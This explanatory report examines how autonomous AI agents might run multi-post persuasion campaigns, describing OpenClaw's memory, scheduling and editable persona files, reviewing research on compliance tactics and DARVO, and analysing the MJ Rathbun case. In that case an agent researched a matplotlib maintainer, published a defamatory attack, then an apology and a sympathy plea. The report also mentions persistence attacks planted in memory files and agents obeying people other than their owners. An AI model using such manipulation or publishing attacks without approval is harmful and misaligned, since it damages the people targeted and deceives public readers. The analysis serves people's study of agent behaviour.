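# Sequenced persuasion by autonomous AI agents across public posts

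## What a sequenced persuasion campaign by an agent is

Sequenced persuasion is an attempt to influence an audience with several messages whose order matters, such as a complaint, then an apology, then a plea. Autonomous agents may do this, as people often do. An autonomous agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory and acts for hours or days without a person approving each step. It can publish a post, read the replies and publish another in a different tone. It is hard to tell whether the change of tone is part of a strategy, because the posts can look the same either way.

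In an invented example, an agent is trying to get its map of nesting sites into a volunteer-run bird encyclopedia, and the editors delete the map. On Monday morning the agent writes on a birdwatching forum: "Does anyone know how the editors decide what to keep? They deleted my map after four minutes and gave no reason." On Monday evening it writes: "I was too sharp this morning. The editors are volunteers, and I'm sorry for my tone." On Tuesday afternoon it writes: "I've put two weeks into this map. It's hard to keep going when there seems to be no place for it." A moderator who saw any one of these posts would leave it up, and would be right to. But in sequence, the complaint gives readers someone to blame, the apology makes the agent look fair-minded, and the plea leaves readers to work out for themselves who should make room for the map. The agent never asks anyone to pressure the editors,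 but some forum members probably will.

### Terms

A tactic is one recognisable way of trying to persuade an audience, such as accusation, flattery, apology or appeal to authority. A campaign is a series of posts by one actor that serve one goal, and its sequence is the order in which the tactics appear. The bird-map campaign used an accusation, then an apology, then a sympathy appeal. A sympathy appeal presents the author as hurt, excluded or in need so that readers take the author's side. Escalation is a move to a harsher tactic or a wider audience after an earlier attempt fails. The agent therefore escalated on Monday morning when it took a dispute with a few editors to a whole forum, even though its tone softened from then on.

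These labels describe how posts appear to a reader, not what the agent intended. Applying them takes some judgement. For example, a reader could fairly call the Monday morning post a question rather than an accusation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning or weakens it, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion differs from both because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

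Sympathy appeals are hard to classify using these distinctions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation as manipulation because the appeal works on emotion and bypasses deliberation, but adds that peer pressure and charm can be manipulative even though they do not seem to bypass reason. A post is not manipulative just because it is sad. The Tuesday post would be honest if a person had spent a fortnight on the map, but coming from an agent that drew it in twenty minutes, it misstates a fact that readers rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses instead on influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. By that standard, the order of the posts could itself be the problem, because someone who sees only the Tuesday post does not know that it is the third step in a sequence.

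### How an agent keeps a goal for days

A language model receives a stretch of text, called its context, and produces more text. On its own, it does not carry a goal from one day to the next. Any apparent persistence comes from the surrounding software, which controls what goes into the context and when.

OpenClaw is convenient to study because it keeps most of what shapes an agent's behaviour in plain text files and its documentation is public. It is an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and a command line. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. By late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

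The core of the agent is a loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page, a run takes in a message, assembles the context, calls the model, executes any tool calls in the model's output, and saves the record. The result of each tool call goes back to the model, which then selects the next action. Li and colleagues found no default limit on the number of steps in the March 2026 version. The current documentation lists a 48-hour limit on each attempt by a model, which the operator (the person or group that sets up the agent and can send it instructions) can remove.

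The tools include shell commands, file operations and web requests, and OpenClaw can also send messages through services such as Discord and Slack. An agent with the login details for a blog or forum can publish a post about as easily as it can rename a file. OpenClaw can pause to ask the operator to confirm certain actions, but the operator can also approve all later actions of the same type. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft security assessment that found most users do this for convenience.

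According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk," and there is no hidden state. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, OpenClaw condenses it, but first runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important.

Alongside its memory files, an OpenClaw agent has a persona file, SOUL.md, that describes who it is. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to have opinions and ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve," along with a request to tell the user about any change. An OpenClaw personality guide also offers a prompt for having the agent rewrite the file with strong opinions and no hedging. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week laboratory trial of a version of OpenClaw that inserted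 the persona and instruction files into the context on every turn and let the agent edit all of them. During a campaign, an agent that loses an argument could add a line to its persona file about never backing down, and the model would then read that line before writing each later post.

The SOUL.md template tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, and OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template, which holds the operating instructions, lists tweets and public posts among the things to ask about first. But these are only instructions in the model's context, which it may not follow. According to the memory documentation, a note about approval "does not enforce policy". The AGENTS.md template also allows the agent to commit and push its own changes to a code repository without asking, which publishes them if a website builds automatically from that repository.

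An agent also needs a trigger to run when nobody is talking to it. In OpenClaw's original design, the trigger was a timer called the "heartbeat". Its default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. Each time the timer fires, the model receives a standard message with instructions to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and send a fixed all-clear if nothing needs attention. The message also includes the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." An old goal should therefore lapse unless it is in the checklist, which the agent can rewrite. Newer versions have moved the heartbeat into a general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page describes one "Proactive check" job, which still runs every 30 minutes by default and has a private scratch note that the agent can update during a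 run. Other jobs can run at exact times, so a post for Tuesday afternoon can be scheduled on Monday.

The AGENTS.md template suggests that the agent check email, calendar and social mentions two to four times a day, so a reply to one post becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next.

That is enough for an agent to run a campaign over several days, but agents made little use of it in the trial by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty researchers interacted with a handful of OpenClaw agents over Discord and email. People started most of the agents' actions. An agent could have kept a goal alive by writing a to-do list into HEARTBEAT.md, but the agents did this very rarely or never. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and even one that had been told to act autonomously did so. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, which may partly explain this, but the researchers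 still saw no such self-direction after fixing the setup. The models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and later ones may well take more initiative. Still, this is a reason to look for a person's instructions before assuming that an agent had a plan.

### Four explanations of an order

Someone who finds the bird-map posts on the forum knows their order and little else. The best-documented real case, that of an agent called MJ Rathbun, presents the same difficulty. If the order isn't due to chance, which is a separate statistical question, it could have come about in at least four ways. Below, words like "chose" and "expected" refer to behaviour and written reasoning that an observer could check, and imply nothing about an inner life.

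The sequence may be planned, meaning that the agent chose the order in advance because it expected that order to work. The order should then exist before any feedback arrives. An investigator would look for a note from early Monday that lists complaint, apology and plea, a job already set for Tuesday, or a passage of reasoning to the same effect. In OpenClaw, a plan that outlives a session should leave a trace on disk. But a missing memory file doesn't rule out a plan, because within one unbroken session the plan can exist in the conversation alone. A model that reads the same persona file at every wake-up might also arrive at the same next step each time without ever having written it down. An outsider could then predict the order without finding any plan.

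In a reactive sequence, the agent doesn't plan the order of its posts in advance. It writes each one in response to the latest feedback, so different feedback should have produced a different order. If the editors had restored the map at noon on Monday, for example, the agent might have posted a note of thanks that evening. Nobody can rerun the forum, but an experimenter can restart an agent from the same files and give it different replies. A simpler check is whether the agent read any replies between two posts. If it read none, the second post can't have been a reaction to them.

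Post times alone are a poor substitute for that check because they are weak evidence of whether a timer, a reply or a person prompted a post. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, schedules its agents to visit about every four hours. But Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that an early study of the site found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

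The sequence could also come from imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many quarrels, and these often run from outburst to apology to hurt feelings. A model that has begun an online quarrel may continue it in the same order. If so, the sequence should appear even where it can't help the agent reach its goal, such as on a forum with no readers or after the editors have already accepted the map. An agent that was planning its tactics would have no reason to plead for something it already had. There is little direct evidence for imitation. Weidener and colleagues describe a study of Moltbook by Lin and colleagues, which found that agents reproduced human social patterns alongside behaviour peculiar to machines. That study examined how agents form communities, not the order of their tactics, so it makes this explanation only somewhat more plausible.

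Finally, the order of the posts may come from the operator. If it does, the sequence should follow the operator's messages in timing and content, and should disappear without them. The difficulty is deciding how much an instruction covers. Akbulut and colleagues built a version of this distinction into experiments with 10,101 participants. In one condition, the model was given a covert goal and told to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it was given the covert goal and told not to deceive, but was told nothing about such techniques. An operator who writes "now apologise" has directed the sequence itself, whereas one who writes "get the map accepted" has, like the experimenter in the second condition, set the goal but left the agent to choose an apology on Monday evening.

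Instructions may also come from someone who only looks like the operator. Shapira and colleagues recorded agents complying with people who were not their owners. Li and colleagues describe attacks that plant instructions in SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, where they survive a restart and can stay inactive until something triggers them. The agent log records an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, memory changes and outputs. An instruction in that log is good evidence of direction only if an investigator can also tell who sent it.

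Mixed cases are likely, perhaps more so than pure ones. The operator might supply the goal and a combative persona, and the agent might plan the opening complaint, apologise in reaction to a rebuke, and then add the plea in imitation of online quarrels. A plan can also include reactions. OpenClaw's memory tools include "standing intents", stored instructions that take effect when a given event occurs, so an agent could decide on Monday to apologise if the editors object. The apology would depend on the feedback, but the agent would have planned it beforehand, and only the stored intent would show that. Reaction and imitation are even harder to tell apart, because either could produce an apology after a rebuke. The difference may show when the replies stop, because a reactive agent then has nothing left to answer, whereas an imitating one may still go on to the plea.

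A sequence can do harm under any of these explanations. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation, which fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, from harm in the outcome, which occurs if the person changes a belief or an action to their own detriment. Their definition of manipulation includes deliberately circumventing someone's reasoning, and "deliberately" does not fit well with an agent that writes each post with no thought of the next. A harmful outcome doesn't require intent. If forum users turn against the bird encyclopedia's editors, the editors receive the same angry messages whether or not the agent planned the three posts. Counting manipulative techniques doesn't measure the harm either, since in the same experiments their frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. The explanation does affect which remedy would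 work. Having a person read the agent's replies before they are posted might end a reactive sequence, but would do little about an operator who wanted the posts to go out.

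## What research on people says about the order of tactics

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how one message changes a person's response to the next. Most of their experiments measure compliance, which means agreeing to a request. A researcher treats some strangers differently before asking all of them for a favour, then counts how many in each group agree. The results show that order can matter between two people, but they are a weaker guide to cases like the bird-map campaign, where readers came and went and the agent never asked them for anything.

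### Requests in sequence

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request that most people grant and follows it with a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing the products in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had received the earlier call agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. In a second experiment, the researchers first asked some residents to display a tiny road-safety sign. Of these, 76% later agreed to have a large, ugly one on the front lawn, compared with 17% of residents who had received no earlier request.

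Doing a small favour can make people more likely to grant a later request. The usual explanation is self-perception: they start to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski points out that people receive several other requests on an ordinary day, granting some and refusing others, so it is unclear why the researcher's first request should be the one that changes how they see themselves.

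*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no later study has matched the size of the effect in the original experiment, and that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find small effects. The paper also describes its own repeat of the experiment, in which the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland in 2003.

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that nearly everyone refuses, then asks for what they wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) had assistants stop students on campus and ask them to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the assistants asked for help with a single trip to the zoo, and half agreed. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17% agreed, according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Door in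 the Face Technique*.

Cialdini and colleagues argued that people see a retreat from a large request to a smaller one as a concession, and feel they owe one in return. To test this, they had a different person make the smaller request, which removed the concession but kept the order. Compliance dropped to about 11%, compared with 56% when one person made both requests. So the order isn't enough unless the target sees the same person back down.

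This result has held up well. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a replication with 410 people at the University of Cologne that found almost the same pattern 45 years later. It is the only replication listed in FORRT's database entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*. However, a meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), covering 35 years of studies, found that the technique made people more likely to say yes but not reliably more likely to follow through.

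In fear-then-relief, someone frightens the target, the cause of the fear suddenly disappears, and a request follows, with no earlier request needed. *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance* (Dolinski and Nawrat, 1998) reports four field experiments and one laboratory experiment on the tactic. In one, a hidden researcher blew a police whistle at jaywalkers, who looked round and saw no officer. When a student then asked them to fill in a questionnaire, 59% agreed, compared with 46% of those who had heard no whistle. In another, illegally parked drivers found what looked like a ticket on the windscreen. About two-thirds of them helped if it turned out to be a leaflet, compared with fewer than one in ten if it still looked like a real summons.

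Order is essential here, since fear without relief made people less helpful. But much of the evidence comes from one research group. In *Two for the seesaw*, Dolinski bases the case for the technique on studies he conducted with colleagues.

### Attack and a claim of injury

The bird-map agent began with blame and ended with hurt. The closest pattern psychologists have studied is DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender", which Jennifer Freyd described in 1997. Freyd's *What is DARVO?* presents it as a reaction that wrongdoers, particularly sexual offenders, may show when held accountable. They deny the act, attack the person confronting them, and claim to be the real victim.

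*Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment* says that DARVO (deny, attack, reverse victim and offender) can confuse and silence the victim and can also win support from onlookers. Its effect on onlookers makes it more relevant to public posts than a favour asked of one person. DARVO also seems to be common. In a survey cited in the paper, nearly 72% of 138 students who had confronted someone over a wrong reported hearing all three elements. An agent that uses DARVO in its posts could therefore be imitating people or planning.

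The acronym DARVO suggests an order, but researchers have mostly measured whether the elements are present. *Assessing Perpetrator Responses to Confrontation* (Durland, Harsey and Freyd, 2025) describes an attempt to shorten the full DARVO questionnaire. Respondents to the full version rate how closely 72 statements match what they heard, but don't report which came first. Eighteen of the statements are apologies, which Durland and colleagues left out of their analysis because they thought the subject deserved a separate study.

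The experiments have the same gap. In *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, Harsey and Freyd (2020) gave 316 students a victim's account of dating violence, followed by the perpetrator's account. The perpetrator used DARVO in the version half the students read, and took responsibility and expressed remorse in the other. Students who read the DARVO version rated the victim less believable, more abusive and more to blame, and the perpetrator less abusive and less to blame. But they also rated the perpetrator less believable, averaging 1.40 out of 3, compared with 2.15 among the other students.

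In a later experiment with 235 students, DARVO made the perpetrator more believable. *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies* (Harsey and Freyd, 2023) used the case of a professor accused of groping a student. When the professor used DARVO, 60.7% of participants wanted him punished, compared with 82.3% when he didn't. Harsey and Freyd suggest that the two experiments might disagree about believability because they involved different types of violence. The comparison groups may be a simpler explanation. In the 2020 experiment, the perpetrator who didn't use DARVO confessed, and a confession is easy to believe. The professor who didn't use DARVO either said nothing or gave an evasive apology.

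In both experiments the perpetrator made all three moves in one short statement. The results therefore show the effect the combination can have, at least among American students reading invented cases, but not whether attacking first and then claiming injury works better than the reverse order.

The tactic works less well on people who know about it. In the second experiment of the 2020 paper, students who read a short description of DARVO alongside the statements found the perpetrator less believable, and 58% wanted him punished, compared with 43.7% of the other students. But teaching people to spot DARVO could also lead them to disbelieve innocent people, since someone facing a false accusation would naturally deny it, question the accuser and feel wronged. Harsey and Freyd don't know how often innocent people respond this way.

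The claim of injury can also work without the rest of the pattern. In *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which 2,941 people read invented news reports that called one party, or neither, the victim. The label raised support for that party even when a man accused of sexual assault applied it to himself. But the effect was reliable only among readers who later cited the label as an influence. In an earlier study using the real allegations against the US judge Brett Kavanaugh, some readers supported him less when the report called him a victim. These readers were more liberal than most participants and hadn't cited the label. A sympathy appeal can therefore put off some of the audience while winning over others.

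### Apologising before asking

The bird-map agent apologised between its complaint and its plea. Pacific Standard's *The Value of Apologizing Extends to the Blameless* describes a well-known experiment on apologising before a request. On two rainy days in November 2010, a man asked 65 strangers at a large train station whether he could borrow their phone, first telling half of them he was sorry about the rain. According to CBS News' *Want people to trust you?*, 47% of those who heard the apology handed over their phone, compared with 9% of the others.

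The difference is large, but the sample was small, and the man had done nothing wrong. Improbable Research's *Superfluous apologies* (2018) quotes the researchers' warning that repeated or insincere-sounding apologies might have different results.

Evidence on apologies for real failures is less encouraging. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies did worse than silence, particularly if Uber had apologised before or promised to do better. VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?* summarises the theory behind the experiment, which is that an apology signals trustworthiness when it requires some sacrifice. An agent can write one in seconds, so on this theory readers should give it little weight unless the agent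 also gives something up, for example by deleting the accusation.

An evasive apology seems to add little to an attack. In the 2023 DARVO experiment, some participants read a statement in which the professor said he was "very sorry if" the student had felt uncomfortable. This kind of apology slightly lowered ratings of how abusive he had been but had no clear effect on his believability or on whether participants wanted him punished. The bird-map agent's apology, by contrast, admitted a fault. None of these experiments tested a sincere-sounding apology placed between an accusation and a plea.

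### What changes when the posts are public

Any technique that needs one person to receive each step in turn will miss much of a public audience. Suppose that 1,000 people use the birdwatching forum and that each has a 30% chance of seeing each of the agent's three posts, independently of the others. On average, only 27 people would see all three, while 441 would see exactly one. Real readers are less random, because people who enjoy a quarrel will follow it and a single thread keeps the posts together. But a site that ranks posts by popularity may show the apology to people who never saw the complaint, or who saw the complaint only afterwards.

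The people under attack are the most likely to read every post, so door-in-the-face is a plausible way for an agent to put pressure on them. The agent could demand that the lead editor resign and then, after a refusal, ask only for its map back. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* lists different requesters and unrelated causes as reasons for the technique to fail, but here the requester would be the same and the requests would be related. It also describes the smaller request as coming immediately, which an agent that checks for replies every half hour might not manage. The editor would also have to answer in public, where giving way might look weak and anyone could scroll up and point out the trick. The Program on Negotiation warns that the technique may become less effective if people detect it.

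Foot-in-the-door would suit readers who have already responded. An agent could ask forum members to "like" its map, record who did, and later ask those people to write to the editors. The gain would probably be small, because results since 1966 have been weak. Simply Psychology also says that the technique fails when the same person makes both requests, although Freedman and Fraser introduced themselves as the same consumer group on both phone calls.

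Fear-then-relief should have very little effect in public posts. Onlookers have nothing to be relieved about, and the editors' relief would probably fade before a request arrived hours later. The tactic would have a better chance of working if an agent used it in a live chat with one editor.

DARVO should keep much more of its effect in public posts than tactics that need several posts, because it fits into one. Every reader sees the denial, the attack and the claim to be the victim together. Even readers who dislike such a post may adopt part of it. *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* (Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) found that people who watched others deny discrimination online condemned the denial but also adopted it.

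Order can still affect a public audience that sees enough of the sequence. Clearer Thinking's *Report #14* describes a replication of a study on partial election results, in which the order of the vote counts changed how much people suspected fraud, though this was an order of numbers rather than tactics. PsyPost's *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* reports on five experiments with 848 people, including one with Reddit users. Observers were more lenient towards someone who was rude in return than towards someone who was rude first. An agent's accusation should therefore do better if readers believe that the other side started it. The bird-map agent encouraged that belief in its first post by saying that the deletion came after four minutes, so readers didn't need to have seen the deletion themselves.

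The research supports only a modest prediction about the full sequence of accusation, apology and plea. The plea should have much of its effect even on its own, because a claim of injury can win support without the earlier steps. The apology might help with readers who saw the accusation, if it sounds sincere and the agent doesn't keep repeating it. If the agent attacks again afterwards, the apology will probably count against it. These predictions assume that readers would sympathize with an agent as they do with a person, but in these experiments only humans asked for sympathy.

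## The matplotlib case: one agent's posts from accusation to plea

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. It soon apologised, and it also published a plea to be treated like any other contributor. The posts resemble the bird-map campaign and are far better documented than most posts by agents. Rathbun worked on GitHub, where much of its activity is public. Later, an anonymous person who says they ran the agent released a statement and a persona file. But the agent's private logs are missing, so its reasons for posting are much harder to establish than what it posted.

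### The rejected code

The operator had set Rathbun up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. On 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, it submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, to matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The volunteers who maintain matplotlib can either merge a pull request into the code or close it. Pull request 31132 replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. Rathbun reported that this cut the operation's running time by 36%.

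Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request. He wrote that Rathbun's own website described it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) explains that matplotlib was receiving a surge of poor code from AI tools and required any new code to involve a human who understood it. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh adds that he had found the speed-up himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

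### The four posts

Rathbun's first response was a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It relied mainly on accusation. Rathbun wrote that the pull request had threatened Shambaugh and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom", adding, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." The agent also searched his GitHub record, found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, and called him a hypocrite. According to Shambaugh, it left out context and presented invented details as fact.

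The post also contains flattery. Rathbun had looked up Shambaugh's personal projects, which included computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device, and used them to argue that he was "better than this". It also described the closure as discrimination, so the post combines an attack with a claim to be the victim, as DARVO does. Labeling this post "accusation" and the last one "sympathy appeal" can obscure that the claim of injury was there from the start and that only the proportions changed later.

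Rathbun aimed the post at both the matplotlib maintainers and open-source developers in general. It left a link to the post on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by username and telling him to judge "the code, not the coder". The other maintainers would see this too, so the comment pressed all of them to reconsider the code. In the post, Rathbun asked whether "we" were going to let gatekeepers like Shambaugh decide who could contribute, inviting other developers to disapprove of him.

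The attempt failed badly on the pull request, where the comment with the link drew 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, by Longterm Wiki's count. It did better elsewhere, with about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet taking the agent's side, by his estimate. These generally appeared where people had linked directly to Rathbun's blog rather than to Shambaugh's account or the full discussion. The estimate is his impression of comments about himself, but if it is roughly right, the accusation persuaded people by itself, and many of them may never have seen the apology or the plea.

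The second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), reads like a work report, with headings for what the agent did, what it learned, what got in its way and what it would do next. Under "Counterattack", Rathbun listed writing a "scathing blog post", publishing it, linking to it from the pull request and making it "a permanent public record". The lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". One obstacle was a mistake in the first post's web address, which led the agent to delete its comment on the pull request and post it again with a working link.

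The tactic is still accusation, since Rathbun again blamed the closure on ego. The audience is less clear. Some of the report seems to be for open-source developers, whom it urges to welcome improvements from anyone. But it also says where the agent's copy of a command-line tool was stored, which few developers would care about. Details like that were probably meant for the operator, who had told the agent to blog about its work so that they could follow it without getting messages.

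In the third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", Rathbun apologised and acknowledged that it had broken the project's code of conduct. On the pull request it wrote, "You're right that my earlier response was inappropriate and personal." The apology was mainly for the maintainers, and the word "truce" in the title implies a request that they drop the quarrel.

The agent gave up very little by apologizing. Shambaugh notes that the attack stayed online afterward, although Longterm Wiki reports that someone later removed or renamed the post.

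"The Silence I Cannot Speak" is the sympathy appeal. Rathbun described itself as different from other contributors and wrote that "the pain of being silenced is real", even for something like itself. It said that people had rejected its work because it was "too difficult". It asked for no special treatment, only to be judged by what it made rather than by what it was. *Misaligned PRs* (2026) reproduces the ending, in which Rathbun promised to keep contributing and to keep speaking "even when the world would rather I stay silent". A joke follows, adapting the battle speech from *Braveheart* with pull requests in place of lives.

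In the plea, the agent addressed the whole open-source community, and its request was no longer about one piece of code. It is therefore debatable whether the four posts belong to a single campaign. They do if the goal was acceptance for AI contributors, but if the goal was to get pull request 31132 merged, the campaign may have ended with the apology.

### When each post appeared

The second post describes the first as already published, so their order is clear. Longterm Wiki puts the attack about 30 to 40 minutes after the closure. Shambaugh found from GitHub data that Rathbun was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening, 10 February, until Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours in. That would be early on Wednesday, 11 February, which matches the date in the post's web address.

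"Two Hours of War" has a time stamp of exactly midnight on 11 February. This looks like the default for a post that has a date but no time, so it shouldn't count as evidence of when the post was published. In the post, Rathbun wrote that everything since it submitted the pull request had happened "in the last two hours". If so, the second post followed the first by well under two hours, and the agent had already been running for at least six hours when it submitted its code.

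Longterm Wiki dates the apology to later on 11 February. It isn't fully reliable, since it attributes a remark about warnings on several projects to "Two Hours of War", and the original contains no such remark. But Shambaugh's first account, which Longterm Wiki dates to 12 February, mentions that Rathbun had apologised on the pull request and in a post. The apology therefore came within about two days of the attack, and probably within one.

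The plea is harder to date because neither Shambaugh nor Longterm Wiki gives a time for it. *Misaligned PRs* seems to describe the text as a comment on Shambaugh's first account, which would make that copy later than the apology, but the agent could have posted the same text on its own blog earlier. The blog's commit history, which records when each file was added or changed, could settle this. Until someone checks it, "accusation, apology, plea" is the most likely order but remains unconfirmed. If the plea came before the apology, the agent complained about its treatment in different ways before backing down.

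The operator says that after Rathbun linked to its attack, it reported negative feedback on the pull request, and that they replied, "you should act more professional". The operator doesn't say when this happened. It must have been after the first post, and probably soon after, because the reaction on the pull request was hostile. The message could have prompted the apology or arrived after it.

In the plea, Rathbun complained that it had been told to be "more professional" when it was simply being honest. If this refers to the operator's message, the plea came after that message. It would also mean that the agent had turned a private correction from its operator into a public grievance, which readers would naturally blame on the maintainers. But people often tell someone who is being rude online to "be more professional", so a critic could easily have used the same words.

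### The operator and the persona file

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, they told Rathbun to schedule reminders for itself to check for mentions, find projects, write code and respond to issues. They also told it to blog frequently, reflect on how to improve and document its dealings on GitHub. So before anyone rejected its code, the agent already had a public outlet and a standing instruction to use it.

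The operator says they gave very little guidance after that. Typical messages were "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When Rathbun told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Rathbun apparently kept asking for instructions, as the agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues did, and the operator told it to stop.

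The operator denies telling Rathbun to attack Shambaugh's profile or reviewing the post before it went out. Between these denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", and Shambaugh takes the statement as a denial. The slip is still awkward because this sentence bears most directly on who chose the tactics.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". It also reports that the operator never explained why they let the agent run for six days after the attack.

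The operator also published Rathbun's SOUL.md, which is largely OpenClaw's standard file with a more aggressive character. The opening line tells the agent that it is important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" Later the file says, "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" and tells the agent not to let humans or AI intimidate it, to have strong opinions, to call things out and to champion free speech. The file also has lines that urge restraint, including "Charm over cruelty" and a section headed "The Only Real Rule", which starts with "Don't be an asshole."

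Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It doesn't mention revenge or contain the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It makes the first post easy to understand, because a model that reads those lines before every action is likely to treat a rejected pull request as something to fight about. It explains the agent's next move much less well. An apology goes against "Don't stand down" but follows from the rule about not being an asshole, so the file is consistent with either an apology or another attack.

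It is also uncertain who wrote the file. Spelling mistakes suggest a human wrote some of the lines, but others look like AI writing, and the standard SOUL.md invites the agent to edit it. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added, and mentions that Rathbun spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for agents. Rathbun also published a copy of the file in a post about its internal setup, and the two copies match except for some missing lines at the end. But the operator could control both, so the match is weak evidence that the file is genuine.

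### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh puts 75% odds on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human posing as an agent. The 75% includes cases where the operator wrote a combative persona file and cases where the agent made the file combative through its own edits. He thinks the operator supplied some lines, the agent added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

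He has a lot of evidence that software wrote the posts. Rathbun researched his history and produced two posts of around 1,000 words each, one after the other, faster than a person could have done by hand. It was active at regular intervals day and night. The posts read like AI prose and use straight apostrophes. The operator's statement wanders, has spelling mistakes and uses curly apostrophes, which suggest a word processor.

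Most of this is evidence against a human posing as an agent, but little of it is evidence against a human giving the agent orders. Someone could have typed "write a post calling out this guy" in a few seconds, and the public record would look the same. The 59 hours of activity are also weak evidence against this, since an agent can run all night on an instruction from the evening before.

Some of Shambaugh's other points do bear on whether a human directed the agent. Nobody had much reason to expect the quarrel to go viral. The agent apologised and didn't attack anyone else, which would be odd if the operator were a troll. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no human was cleaning up after the agent. The operator also eventually came forward. These points rest on reasonable guesses about how a troll would behave, but a troll who wanted to watch an argument about AI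 might have found an apology just as entertaining.

The argument that a human directed the agent rests mostly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole statement, and could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Possible motives include attention and the excitement around OpenClaw. Someone created a cryptocurrency token named after Rathbun within hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the operator. He also considers whether a human posed as the agent, and cites an early Tsinghua University study in support. The study estimated that humans pretending to be bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook, though he says it may include people who merely prompted their agents.

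Others were more sceptical from the beginning. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on doubts from the discussion site Hacker News, where people pointed out that it is trivial to prompt a bot to behave this way while staying in full control. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) says that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. *Misaligned PRs* raises the concern that humans are now pretending to be bots, but concludes that this text looks from the outside like the work of a real bot.

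Two readers of Shambaugh's blog made more specific arguments. One thought that the attack was too sharp a change from the agent's earlier posts and that a human who took the rejection personally had been role-playing through the agent. Another suggested that someone might have seen the reaction to the attack and told the agent to "up the wounded gazelle look but tone down the accusations". This second idea would explain the order of the posts and not only the first one. The operator's "you should act more professional" roughly matches the part about toning down the accusations. There is no sign of an instruction to look wounded, but the operator could have given one in a private message.

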